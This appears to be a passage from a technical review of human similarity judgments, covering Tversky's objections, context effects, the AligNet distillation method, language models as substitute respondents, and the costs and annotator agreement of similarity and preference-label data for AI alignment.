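Tversky proposed that people group the options and then give more weight to the features that define the groups. When Poland is one of the options, Hungary and Poland form an Eastern European pair, which leaves Austria with Sweden.

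### How well the objections hold up

Asymmetry is the least serious problem for maps. Tversky expected it to disappear when people judge how similar two things are to each other, and he accepted that symmetry is often a useful approximation. An odd-one-out question also doesn't specify which item is compared to which.

For the triangle inequality, Tversky had only an anecdote. Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, tested it with 431 online participants. They assumed that similarity equals e^(−distance), a rule proposed by Roger Shepard, which turns the inequality into

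Sim(A,C) ≥ Sim(A,B) × Sim(B,C)

If Jamaica and Cuba have a similarity of 0.8, and Cuba and Russia 0.7, then Jamaica and Russia must have a similarity of at least 0.56 (0.8 × 0.7). The participants' ratings of countries and everyday objects violated this rule. However, the result depends on how the ratings are converted to similarities. For instance, if the lowest rating is converted to zero, it represents an infinite distance, and a single such rating can break the rule.

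Abstract concepts provide similar cases. In *Networks of Emotion Concepts*, people rated "love" as highly similar to both "missing" and "forgiving", but rated those two as very dissimilar from each other.

Comparisons alone can't show that the triangle inequality fails, because adding a large enough constant to every distance makes it hold without changing which distances are larger. A map can therefore fit comparisons that seem to violate the inequality, though it may need extra dimensions.

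Robert Nosofsky's reply was to keep the map but let attention stretch or shrink its dimensions. Put Jamaica at (0, 0), Cuba at (0, 1) and Russia at (1, 1), where the first coordinate is geography and the second is politics. If w is the weight on geography and 1 − w the weight on politics, the squared distances are:

- Jamaica to Cuba: 1 − w
- Cuba to Russia: w
- Jamaica to Russia: 1

The distances satisfy the triangle inequality for any fixed w. But if people think only of geography for the first pair (w = 1) and only of politics for the second (w = 0), both distances fall to zero while the third stays at 1, which violates the inequality. Yearsley and colleagues object that changing the weights explains violations only after the fact, unless something else predicts the weights.

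The context effect has turned out to be weaker than Tversky's table suggests. Some students may consider Austria closer to the Nordic countries and others closer to Eastern Europe. Adding Norway to the options would then split the first group's votes between Norway and Sweden, so Sweden would lose support without anyone changing their mind. In Tversky's data, the share choosing any Nordic country fell only from 49% to 40%, a difference of about three students. This context effect may largely be a disagreement between people, much like the one between the two kinds of diner.

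Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, checked this by also asking people to rank the options, which prevents vote-splitting. They replicated Tversky's effect in the choices, where it averaged 4.75 percentage points, but found none in their combined ranking data. Anchored triplets also avoid vote-splitting because they have only two candidates, but grids don't, because similar dishes compete for a limited number of clicks.

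Vote-splitting doesn't explain every context effect. In *Context effects in similarity judgments*, Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues asked 210 online workers which of three spirals was most like a target. Two differed from the target by the same proportion, one larger and one smaller, and the third differed in the same direction as one of them, its neighbour. The neighbour lost votes when the third spiral was about as good a match, but gained votes when the third was clearly worse. A second experiment, with lines of different lengths, repeated the pattern only when the third line was longer than the target. A study that mixes similarly good and clearly worse third options could find almost no overall effect because the gains and losses cancel out.

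### What averaging over third items leaves out

Odd-one-out studies, such as *From photos to sketches*, deal with context by averaging each pair's similarity over many different third items. The resulting score can be used to build a map, but it won't predict what people choose when a particular third item makes an unusual feature stand out.

The average also depends on which items the researcher included. Tversky had people rate pairs of neighbouring countries, in lists that were all European, all American, or half and half. People gave higher similarity ratings on average in the mixed lists, presumably because sharing a continent counted for more when the list also included pairs from another continent. Likewise, two desserts could seem more alike in a study of all foods than in a study of desserts.

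### Adding a context image

An alternative to averaging is to give the model the context. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) did this in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, using answers from an existing dataset. People had seen a query image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. The researchers turned each answer into six odd-one-out questions, each containing the two chosen images and one of the six rejected images. The rejected image counted as the odd one out, and the query image served as context.

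Their model starts from the coordinates that a pretrained image network gives each picture, and adjusts them to fit the human answers. It then calculates the similarity of images i and j in context c as

s(i,j | c) = x_iᵀ A_c x_j

where x_i and x_j are the adjusted coordinates and A_c is a table of weights that the model computes from the context image. For instance, one question shows a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without context, the model picks the dog, because the other two are vehicles. With a deer as context, it gives more weight to animal features and picks the canoe, as the person did.

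Born and colleagues trained the model on about a million questions and tested it on 125,710 others. They compared it with a model that had the same training but no context, using three image networks, each in an original and a human-aligned version. Context raised accuracy in all six cases, by 7 to 10 percentage points. The 15% improvement in the paper's abstract is a relative increase, from 59.8% to 68.7% for one network.

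These gains don't necessarily show that context changes how people see the three images. People judged each image against the query, so a model without the query lacks part of the question. A fixed map might also do well if it rejected the image furthest from the query, but Born and colleagues don't report that comparison. They acknowledge that two images similar to the query need not be similar to each other. Only one person answered each original question, so the data also can't separate the effects of context from differences between people.

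### Fitting several maps at once

If researchers know which standard people used, they can fit a map for each one. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* did this for appearance, function and setting, once with pictures and once with words. Its six maps used 146,150 judgments from 695 students, but each pair of objects appeared only about three to five times per map. The picture and word maps for the same standard were similar, so the instructions seem to have mattered more than the medium. Participants had practised with feedback on which answers fitted the instructions, which probably made them more consistent than an ordinary crowd.

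Fitting each map separately ignores what the maps have in common. Zhang, Maji and Tomioka (2015), in *Jointly Learning Multiple Measures of Similarities from Triplet Comparisons*, give every item one shared set of coordinates and let each view reweight them. A view can be an attribute, such as taste, or a group of people. In view t, the squared distance between items i and j is

D_t(i,j) = (x_i − x_j)ᵀ M_t (x_i − x_j)

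where M_t is a d × d table of weights that can't produce a negative squared distance. For the four dishes, the shared map has one axis for taste and one for healthiness. The taste group's M_t has a 1 for taste and zeros elsewhere, and the health group's has a 1 for healthiness. Zhang and colleagues fit the model by adjusting the shared coordinates and the weights in turn.

With n items, d dimensions and T views, the numbers to fit are:

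| Method | Numbers to fit | 200 birds, d = 10, T = 6 | 1,854 objects, d = 66, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled map | nd | 2,000 | 122,364 |
| Separate maps | ndT | 12,000 | 244,728 |
| Shared map with reweighting | nd + d²T | 2,600 | 131,076 |

The number of answers needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of coordinates, so a second, separate map of the THINGS objects would about double the total. Reweighting the first map's dimensions would add about 7%, if the two views share those dimensions.

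Zhang and colleagues tested the method on crowd judgments of 200 bird species, based on whole photographs or on close-ups of parts such as the beak or wing. In one test, they treated a close-up view as new and used between 100 and 1,000 triplets from it, alongside 3,000 from the other five views. The shared model predicted new answers better than a separate map until the new view had about 700 triplets, after which the separate map did at least as well. Sharing is therefore most useful when a new view has few triplets.

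Whether pooling is harmful depends on how often the views agree. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, one pooled map was good enough when the views nearly always agreed on a triplet. The shared model had the greatest advantage when the views agreed fairly often. The bird views agreed little more than half the time, about what chance would give, and sharing helped less.

Often nobody knows which standard a worker used. Lu and colleagues train a neural network to produce several maps and estimate how much weight each worker gives to each one. The weights also depend on the question. If two of three symbols are red and all three have different shapes, colour gives an obvious answer, so the model gives colour more weight for everyone. If two maps give equally clear answers, the model relies on the worker's usual preference. A study that collects only a few answers from each worker can't estimate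 that preference well.

Adding maps also makes it easier to fit noise. Lu and colleagues describe an earlier method that tries to make at least one map agree with each answer. But an anchored triplet has only two possible answers, so if two maps disagree on it, one of them will match whichever answer is given. A fairer test is to fix each worker's weights first, then predict that worker's held-out answers.

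### Whose judgments the datasets contain

Before attributing disagreement to culture or expertise, researchers should check whether the instructions caused it. The instructions in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* let participants choose the odd one out by meaning or by appearance, so two people with identical views of the objects could give different answers.

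There is some evidence that similarity judgments differ between cultures. Evers and Lakens obtained data from an earlier replication of Tversky's experiment with drawn faces, in which 13 of 60 Chinese participants and 27 of 65 Australians picked a particular frowning face as most like a neutral one. The difference is probably not due to chance, but it comes from one set of drawings and doesn't show how much whole maps would differ.

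Many large datasets can't show whether one map fits everyone, because of how researchers recruited people. Muttenthaler and colleagues used only workers in the United States for their sets of objects, adjectives and foods, and did not record the workers' ages. *Taste Metaphors Ground Emotion Concepts Through the Shared Attribute of Valence* also limited its odd-one-out task to people in the United States whose primary language was English. These restrictions remove some variation, but they also prevent comparisons between countries or languages. Comparing pastry chefs with other diners would similarly require recording which participants were chefs.

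The choice of items is an even greater limitation for AI alignment. THINGS contains concrete nouns that a photograph can show, which excludes "betrayal" and "consent". The sets of adjectives, emotion words and abstract nouns are more relevant, but they contain only single words, whereas an AI system has to judge actions in particular circumstances.

People may well disagree more about actions than about objects. For example, someone who focuses on honesty will say that lying to protect a friend is more like lying for money than like giving a friend money, while someone who focuses on motives will say the opposite. A map that pools their judgments could put the protective lie halfway between the other two acts, where neither person would place it. A system penalized for lying for money would then be only half as sure that the protective lie is wrong as the first person would want, and surer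 than the second would want.

Collecting answers from more people would make that halfway position more precise, but it would still be wrong for both groups. Separate maps would preserve the disagreement, and each could predict its own group's answers well. Comparing held-out accuracy therefore can't settle which map the system should use, because that is a choice between values.

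## Using a model to extend a small set of human judgments

THINGS has 4.7 million human answers about 1,854 photographs. ImageNet has 1.28 million photographs, far too many to cover as densely with human answers. A cheaper option is to fit a teacher model to the existing answers and use it to predict answers about the other photographs. How much the human answers add depends on how closely models match people before any adjustment.

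### How closely models already match people

Image models on their own often match people poorly. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* tested seven of them on the THINGS odd-one-out questions, where guessing is right 33.3% of the time. Two classifiers trained on ImageNet labels were right 35% of the time. DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, did best at 51%.

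Multimodal language models, which take both text and images, come closer. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, picked people's most common answer to 61.3% of a separate set of questions about broadly different objects, about as often as a single person matched the majority of the others (61.9%). Newer models may well do better.

A model can agree poorly with people even when it has the relevant information. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, point out that a model can use the same dimensions as people but weight them differently, which makes its similarities look less human than they are. Agreement also depends on which layer of the model is used. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that convolutional networks matched people best in their final layer,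 while transformers trained on images paired with text matched them best in their middle layers.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, split the similarities in each of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions and checked how often each dimension reappeared in other models. Online raters saw no clear pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, but judged that 80% of the most shared ones grouped images at least partly by object or concept. Models with more of these shared dimensions also predicted human similarity judgments better. Many models therefore seem to contain dimensions that people use, mixed with others that people find hard to interpret.

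### Reweighting a network's features

If a network has the right features but the wrong weights, a linear transformation can correct it. It replaces each image's coordinates x with

x′ = Wx + b

where W is a table of weights and b is a shift, both fitted to human answers. Suppose a network scores dishes on brownness and sweetness, and gives tiramisu (2, 1), steak (2, 0) and cheesecake (0, 1). The dot product is 4 for tiramisu and steak but only 1 for tiramisu and cheesecake, so the network picks the cheesecake as the odd one out. If W halves brownness and doubles sweetness, the two dot products become 1 and 4, and the network picks the steak. The same W also applies to a photograph that nobody has judged. A SPoSE map can't do this, because it has coordinates only for the items in the study.

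The network that became the AligNet teacher, SigLIP-So400m, gives each image 1,152 coordinates, so W has about 1.3 million entries. Fitting that many numbers to answers about 1,854 photographs could easily destroy distinctions that THINGS doesn't cover, such as those between breeds of dog. The researchers therefore added the penalty

λ‖W − w̄I‖²

where w̄ is the average of the entries on W's diagonal, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If W equalled w̄I, it would stretch the whole space evenly and leave every image's nearest neighbours unchanged. The penalty pulls W towards that harmless case.

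The researchers also changed what W has to predict. Most THINGS questions were answered by only one worker, so the data don't show how divided people would be. They first fitted VICE to the answers, then used its probabilities as targets for W. For tiramisu, cheesecake and steak, the target might be 70% for the steak and 15% for each dessert, instead of 100% for whichever dish the worker chose.

The transformation raised SigLIP-So400m's accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a reported noise ceiling of 66.67%. Accuracy rose from about a third of the way between chance and the ceiling to about 85% of the way.

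### How AligNet makes more answers

AligNet uses this adjusted network to produce a much larger dataset, then trains other networks on it:

1. Fit W and b for SigLIP-So400m, which learned from images paired with text, and leave the rest of the network unchanged. The result is the teacher model.
2. Run the ImageNet photographs through the teacher and sort them into 500 clusters with k-means, a method that groups nearby points.
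3. Draw 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. Random triplets would nearly always show three unrelated things.
4. Calculate the three dot products in each triplet and turn them into probabilities with the softmax function. These probabilities are called soft labels.
5. Train another image network, the student, until its own probabilities are close to the teacher's. This step is called distillation.

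The loss for one triplet in step 5 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence

Σ p ln(p / q)

where p is the teacher's probability for each pair, q is the student's, and the sum runs over the three pairs. If the teacher gives 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 and the student gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the loss is 0.12. It is zero when the two agree exactly. A second penalty keeps the student's parameters close to their original values, so that it doesn't forget its earlier training.

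Training the students directly on the human answers would be simpler, but Lampinen and Greff (2025) explain in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* that powerful networks overfit such a small set of images and lose many of their earlier skills. When the researchers trained two networks this way, accuracy at recognising ImageNet categories from a single example nearly always fell below the original network's. The retrained networks also predicted the THINGS answers less well than the AligNet students did.

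### Testing the students on three levels of similarity

*Evaluating and supervising vision models with multi-level similarity judgments* (Born, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) describes Levels, a new test set collected because THINGS has few questions that compare items within one category. Levels has three types of odd-one-out question. Coarse-grained questions show images from three different categories, fine-grained questions show three images from the same category, and class-boundary questions show two images from one category and one from another. The 473 participants in the final dataset each answered 330 questions, and five people answered each question.

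| | Coarse-grained | Fine-grained | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's agreement with the majority of the others | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |
| Seven networks before training | 35.5–57.4% | 40.8–62.9% | 70.4–93.7% |
| Teacher | 68.0% | 58.9% | 93.1% |
| The same seven networks as AligNet students | 65.7–68.6% | 58.9–62.9% | 93.1–94.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3% | 61.3% | 89.9% |
| People's median response time | 3.25 s | 3.07 s | 2.04 s |

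Some of the models score above human agreement, which is possible because their answers are fixed. The students improved most on coarse-grained questions, which make up most of THINGS. On fine-grained questions, they did no better overall than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the best student had scored the same before training.

The student networks' uncertainty also became more like people's. On coarse-grained questions, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. The gains carried over to other formats. For one set of images that people had arranged on a screen, the networks' rank correlations with people's similarity judgments rose to about 0.75, from between 0.04 and 0.49.

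The students also improved at tasks that don't involve similarity judgments. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* reports improvements in 32 of 40 one-shot tests, in which a network learns each category from a single labelled example. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The benefit was smaller for networks that were already strong. SigLIP students got slightly worse at recognising corrupted images and artistic renditions, and a newer version, SigLIP2, did not improve or lost accuracy on several such tests.

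### Which gains come from people

AligNet combines human answers with a strong teacher, clustering and distillation, any of which could explain the improvements. To separate their effects, the researchers repeated the procedure with a teacher that had not been adjusted to human answers, and also tested each network with only its own linear transformation. The table shows accuracy on THINGS.

| Network | Original | Distillation from the unadjusted teacher | Linear transformation only | AligNet |
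|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on ImageNet (ViT-B) | 34.9% | 47.5% | 45.5% | 60.5% |
| DINOv2 | 51.2% | 49.5% | 60.5% | 62.1% |
| SigLIP, base size | 43.2% | 46.4% | 61.5% | 62.5% |
| Average of all seven | 41.5% | 48.2% | 54.3% | 61.1% |

AligNet added 19.6 points on average, and the version without human answers added 6.7, so about two thirds of the gain in matching people depends on human data. For SigLIP, the linear transformation alone achieved almost all of the gain, so training on 10 million artificial answers added little if the aim was only to predict the human judgments in THINGS.

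In the one-shot tests, by contrast, most of the improvement came from distilling the teacher, with or without human answers. The human-adjusted teacher produced better students in 80 of 110 comparisons, but usually by a small margin. The choice of triplets mattered more. Random triplets gave much worse results than triplets based on clusters, while triplets based on ImageNet's labels worked as well as clusters. Most of the one-shot benefit remained with a hundredth as many triplets. The 32 improvements out of 40 are therefore weak evidence for the practical value of similarity judgments. This comparison doesn't settle how much of the gain on ImageNet-A came from the human answers.

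In a further test, the researchers took the 200 pairs of same-category images whose similarities differed most between a student of the adjusted teacher and a student of the unadjusted one, and asked 49 people to rate how alike the images in each pair were. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the similarities from the adjusted teacher's student and at −0.12 with those from the unadjusted teacher's student. However, the researchers told the raters to judge content and ignore superficial visual features. This favours the adjusted teacher's student, because the other student seems to have separated images by features such as colour and style.

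### Language models as substitute respondents

A language model can answer similarity questions without being fitted to human judgments. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave each of 77 downloadable models 35,000 anchored triplets about 128 THINGS objects. They fitted a map to each model's answers and compared it with the human map. Models trained to follow instructions matched people significantly better than models without this training. The number of parameters and training on images had little effect on the match.

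The comparison is slightly uneven because the models read the names of objects, while the people whose judgments were used to make the human map saw photographs. A model can draw on the fact that lions are tawny, but it has no information about the lighting or pose in a particular photograph.

Sanders and colleagues had several vision-language models rate the similarity of every pair of 360 photographs of rocks on a nine-point scale, a total of 64,620 pairs per model. In the human data, most pairs had only one or two ratings. The maps built from the models' ratings matched the human map well on some dimensions and badly on others. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the correlation was 0.93 for lightness but only 0.32 for red-green hue. Allowing GPT-4o's map ten dimensions instead of eight raised the correlation for hue to 0.80, so the model's ratings contained information about hue that the eight-dimensional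 map had not captured.

A harder test was to predict behaviour that had not been used to make the maps. In an earlier experiment, people had learned to sort rocks into ten geological categories. Sanders and colleagues predicted these people's choices with a standard model of categorisation, in which a rock tends to be put in the category whose known examples are nearest to it on the map. The maps from GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 gave better predictions than the map from human ratings.

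Sanders and colleagues suggest that the models capture a "denoised" form of human perception. This is plausible because one or two ratings per pair leave a lot of noise, but more human ratings might have closed the gap. The models may also have recognised some types of rock and rated rocks of the same type as more alike. Such ratings would help predict how people sort rocks into geological categories without reflecting how similar the rocks look to people.

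A model can at best approximate an average person's judgments. Asking it the same question 30 times measures how much its answers vary, not how much people disagree. Researchers still need human judgments to estimate a noise ceiling or to make separate maps for different groups.

### Artificial answers repeat the teacher's errors

The 10 million AligNet answers contain no information about people beyond what was already in the human answers. The rest comes from SigLIP's earlier training. Generating many artificial answers can average out random errors but not systematic ones. If a teacher model treats tiramisu and meat loaf as alike because both are brown and rectangular, it will make the same mistake in every triplet that contains them, and the student model will learn that mistake.

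The AligNet results show some sign of this. On human ratings of images within single categories, the students improved for animals and cars but showed no apparent difference for fruit, furniture and vegetables. The researchers suspect this is because THINGS has more animals and vehicles. If so, the extension worked mainly where there were already more human answers to build on.

All seven students did at least slightly better than the teacher on the fine-grained Levels questions, so they don't just copy it. Presumably they retained some of what they had learned earlier. The tests with people also show that the students' improvement is not just closer agreement with the teacher. That can't be checked where no human answers exist, and a teacher's high accuracy on the THINGS objects is no reason to trust its judgments about how similar two lies are.

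Agreement among the student networks isn't a check either. The seven networks had quite different representations before training and much more similar ones afterwards. If all seven now put two images close together, they may all have learned to do so from their common teacher.

### A good fit can favour the wrong model

Choosing the teacher raises another problem, because the network that predicts people best after a linear transformation may not be the most human-like one. In the simulation by Avitan and Golan described earlier, one of 20 networks generated the artificial answers. Even with millions of answers, the simulation correctly identified that network less than 80% of the time. The figure was below 50% with 100,000 answers and below 20% with a few thousand. Picking a network at random would be right 5% of the time.

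Limiting every network to 500 coordinates didn't help, so the mistakes weren't explained by some networks having more coordinates, and therefore a larger W, than others. The mistakes also followed a pattern, in which a version of OpenAI's CLIP often scored highest when another network had generated the answers. When Avitan and Golan added ten more networks, the success rate fell to about 70%.

The transformation itself seems to be the cause. It brings every network closer to human judgments and so removes many of the differences between them. The networks it changed most were the hardest to identify. Restricting W, for example by letting it only stretch or shrink existing features, made the right network easier to identify but made the predictions less accurate.

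This may not matter to someone who only wants to predict more answers of the same kind. It does matter when extending the judgments to new material, because two teachers with nearly equal accuracy on THINGS could still make different predictions about images unlike any in it. Avitan and Golan recommend choosing items on which the candidate models make different predictions. If people's answers on such items match one teacher's predictions 60% of the time and the other's 40%, about 200 answers are usually enough to show the difference. A 55% to 45% split takes about 800. These figures exclude answers that pick the third item, which neither teacher predicted.

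### How many fresh answers an audit needs

An audit compares the teacher's answers with new human ones. To measure accuracy to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, it needs roughly

N = 4p(1 − p) / m²

answers, where p is the expected accuracy. At an accuracy of 60%, that is about 1,070 answers for a margin of 3 percentage points, 2,400 for 2 points and 9,600 for 1 point. The formula assumes one answer per question and independent answers, so an audit that relies on a few people or a few images needs more.

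The number of human answers needed to check a teacher doesn't depend on how many artificial answers there are, but each type of material needs its own check. A teacher that is 65% accurate overall could be right about animals but close to guessing about vegetables. Checking ten categories to within 3 percentage points takes about 10,700 human answers, or 0.2% of the number in THINGS.

If accuracy is low in one category, asking several people the same questions can show whether the teacher is wrong or people disagree with one another. Putting 250 questions to 30 people each takes 7,500 answers, so it is cheaper to collect one answer per question in every category first and add repeats only in categories where accuracy looks low. With two such categories out of ten, the whole audit would take about 25,700 answers.

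Researchers should draw the test questions from the material on which they will use the extension, not from the teacher's own clusters. A triplet with two images from one cluster and one from another is already easy for the teacher, so testing only on such triplets would miss the images it has misplaced.

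## What similarity judgments and preference labels cost

The cost of collecting N usable answers from people is roughly

cost = N / (1 − r) × (t × w / 3,600) × (1 + f) + S

where

- r is the share of answers that researchers pay for and then discard,
- t is the number of seconds per answer, including instructions and pauses,
- w is the hourly wage,
- f is the platform's fee as a share of the wage,
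- S is the cost of staff time and anything else that doesn't depend on the number of answers.

The same formula works for similarity judgments and preference labels. The large differences in price come mainly from t and w.

### One set of drawings, two questions

Jensen, Sumanthiran and colleagues (2023), in *Human perception and machine vision reveal rich latent structure*, bought both kinds of answer about the same items, 305 drawings of people made mostly by children. For the similarity judgments, 218 workers on Mechanical Turk saw one drawing above two others and picked the one more like it. Each worker received $1.00 for up to 200 of these anchored triplets, which the researchers expected to take ten minutes. The workers gave 31,832 answers, so each answer cost

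$218 / 31,832 = $0.0068

or about 0.7 cents. Workers could stop early, and only 51 of them finished. If everyone had finished, the price would have been 0.5 cents.

In a second task, 58 workers gave preference labels by choosing the better drawing of a person from each pair. They also received $1.00 each for up to 200 answers. The 10,107 labels cost just under 0.6 cents apiece, slightly less than the similarity judgments because fewer people stopped early. So when people can take in the items at a glance, the two kinds of answer cost about the same.

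Neither figure includes the platform's fee. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing* page lists a fee of 20% of the reward, or 40% for tasks with ten or more workers. At those rates, a similarity judgment would have cost 0.8 or 1.0 cents.

The planned pay was $6 an hour. Kauffman (2026), who relied on Mechanical Turk for full-time work, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that its tasks were typically underpaid. Now that Mechanical Turk has closed, Prolific's rates are a better guide to what a new study would cost. Prolific sets a minimum of $8 an hour and recommends at least $12 (*What is your pricing?*). It then adds a third for universities and non-profits, or about 43% for companies.

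At $12 an hour and four seconds per answer, a similarity judgment costs

4 × $12 / 3,600 = $0.0133

or 1.3 cents. Four seconds allows for instructions and pauses as well as the answer itself. The academic fee raises the price to 1.8 cents. If researchers also discard 15% of the answers, each usable one costs 2.1 cents. The audit of a teacher model described earlier, with its 25,700 human answers, would then cost about $540.

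Staff time can easily cost more than the judgments themselves. Forty hours of a researcher's time at $50 an hour would cost $2,000, about nine times what Jensen and colleagues paid for all their similarity judgments. For a small study, spending days of staff time trying to avoid collecting a few thousand answers makes little sense.

### The bill for THINGS

Hebart and colleagues paid workers $0.10 for every 20 odd-one-out judgments, which comes to $27,587 for the 5,517,400 they collected. Of these, 4.7 million were usable. The table compares this cost with estimates for the same number of usable judgments at other rates.

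| Basis | Cents per answer | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay, including pay for discarded answers | 0.5 per answer collected | $27,600 |
| Actual pay plus a 20% platform fee (estimate) | 0.6 per answer collected | $33,100 |
| The drawing study's rate, without fees or discarded answers (estimate) | 0.7 | $32,000 |
| $12 an hour and four seconds, without fees or discarded answers (estimate) | 1.3 | $63,000 |
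| The same, with the academic fee and 15% of answers discarded (estimate) | 2.1 per usable answer | $98,000 |

Repeating the study today would therefore cost about three times as much as the original, excluding staff time. Most of the increase comes from wages. In the original study, the median answer took 2.8 seconds and the next question appeared half a second later, so workers earned about $5.40 an hour, or less counting the time spent on demographic questions.

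Longer sessions may need higher hourly pay. Prolific cites research suggesting that studies that pay too little attract a narrower group of people. To avoid this, the research recommends about $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and about $16 an hour for half-hour studies. Prolific has an interest in higher wages because it earns a percentage of what researchers pay, but the risk of a skewed sample is real. At $16 an hour, the $98,000 estimate rises to $131,000. Short sessions are cheaper but provide fewer answers from each person, which makes it harder to fit separate maps for different people.

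According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026), past transactions will be available only until January 28, 2027, so anyone who wants to check what an older Mechanical Turk study cost should do so before then.

### A map of 100,000 concepts

The theoretical results leave out constants, so an estimate for a larger map has to start from a real dataset. THINGS has 38 usable answers for each coordinate of its 66-dimensional map of 1,854 objects. The table extends this ratio to 100,000 concepts, at 2.1 cents per usable answer.

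| Assumption | Usable answers | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answers grow with nd, and 66 dimensions are enough | 253 million | $5.3 million |
| Answers grow with nd, but the map needs 132 dimensions | 507 million | $10.6 million |
| Answers grow with dn ln n, with 66 dimensions | 388 million | $8.1 million |
| Answers grow with n², so that each pair appears about as often as in THINGS | 13.7 billion | $285 million |

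Even the first estimate, the most optimistic of these, comes to about 330,000 hours of work. It also assumes that 66 dimensions can describe 54 times as many concepts, which nobody has shown. The map might need extra dimensions to separate concepts that a smaller set doesn't include, such as kinds of cheese or kinds of betrayal.

A rougher map would cost less. For THINGS, a model fitted to 1.46 million answers predicted new answers as well as one fitted to 4.7 million, and collecting answers at the same density would lower the first estimate to about $1.6 million. But random questions would then almost never compare three closely related concepts. At this scale, researchers would probably use a teacher model for most of the answers and spend their money on checking it.

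### Preference labels for chats, long answers and expert work

A person has to read two AI responses before choosing between them. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators each judged 100 short conversations for helpfulness and 100 for harmlessness. They averaged about 57 seconds per judgment, excluding idle pauses of more than 30 seconds. At $12 an hour plus Prolific's academic fee, each judgment would cost 25 cents. When evaluators also explained their reasoning aloud afterwards, the total rose to about six minutes per conversation, or roughly $1.50.

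Long answers take much more time to compare. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports an average of 419 seconds for choosing between two long responses to a deliberately difficult query, which comes to $1.86 per preference label at the same rates. Having people also mark the passages they liked and disliked added only 9% to the time. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages, and each rewrite gave another training pair in which the new version counted as better. One comparison produced 10.4 pairs on average, so the human cost per pair fell to about 19 cents. As with triplets from one grid, the extra pairs are not independent, and nobody compared the rewritten passages with the originals.

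The cost of expert work depends mostly on the expert's hourly rate. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,530 preference labels from practising lawyers on AI-written legal work. The median label took 1.92 minutes, compared with 4.73 minutes for scoring one document against a list of criteria. The researchers valued lawyers' time at $125 an hour for those recruited through a data company and $1,000 for those from large firms. At these rates, a label would cost about $4 or $32, but these are not actual payments, and some of the lawyers were volunteers.

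Because the lawyers worked quickly, they may have relied on document length. The better documents were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge another 300 pairs after reversing which document in each pair was longer. Under some simplifying assumptions, about two thirds of the lawyers' preference for the better documents was associated with length. Length may be a legitimate sign of thorough legal work, but an AI system trained on such labels could learn to pad its answers.

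At the top of the range, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) had professionals from 44 occupations compare deliverables such as reports and spreadsheets. Each comparison took over an hour. The paper doesn't report what the professionals were paid, but at $125 an hour, each comparison would cost more than $125.

Published prices for whole datasets are less precise. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses $1.30 per label, based on a 2022 project that paid crowd workers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 samples. Lambert estimates $1 to more than $10 in *Lecture 7* of a course on training language models. These figures are well above the 25 cents for a short chat, perhaps because they cover longer or harder work.

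AI companies also buy preference labels from specialised vendors, which adds costs beyond the hourly wage. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts a small contract at about $500,000 over six weeks. Buyers often throw out much of the early data because of quality problems. Labels also work best when they compare outputs from the model in training or a closely related one, so data that arrives late may be of little use. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that never contributed to a finished model.

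### How often people agree on what is better

Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time. Banerjee and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which annotators agreed on 63% of comparisons for helpfulness. In their own check, two of the researchers labelled 50 pairs of responses for each of two tasks and agreed on 80% for helpfulness but only 60% for summaries. Patwardhan and colleagues found that professionals agreed 71% of the time.

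Many studies report Cohen's kappa instead, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the two researchers, it was 0.58 for helpfulness and 0.21 for summaries.

Reported agreement between annotators varies widely, partly because researchers calculate it differently. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for a dataset of 40,476 comparisons. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements on the rating scale much more than small ones, so two people who often differ over whether a response is slightly better or slightly worse can still have a high score.

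Selecting which annotations to keep can raise measured agreement further. For an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that weighted kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after several changes. One of these was to collect up to five ratings of each response and keep the three that agreed most. If five people choose between two options by flipping coins, at least three always agree, so the same rule would turn pure guessing into perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on HelpSteer2's five-point scale, but it still makes people look more consistent than they are. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of only 0.389 for preferences calculated from the individual annotators' ratings in HelpSteer2, and 0.268 for another dataset with four annotators per pair.

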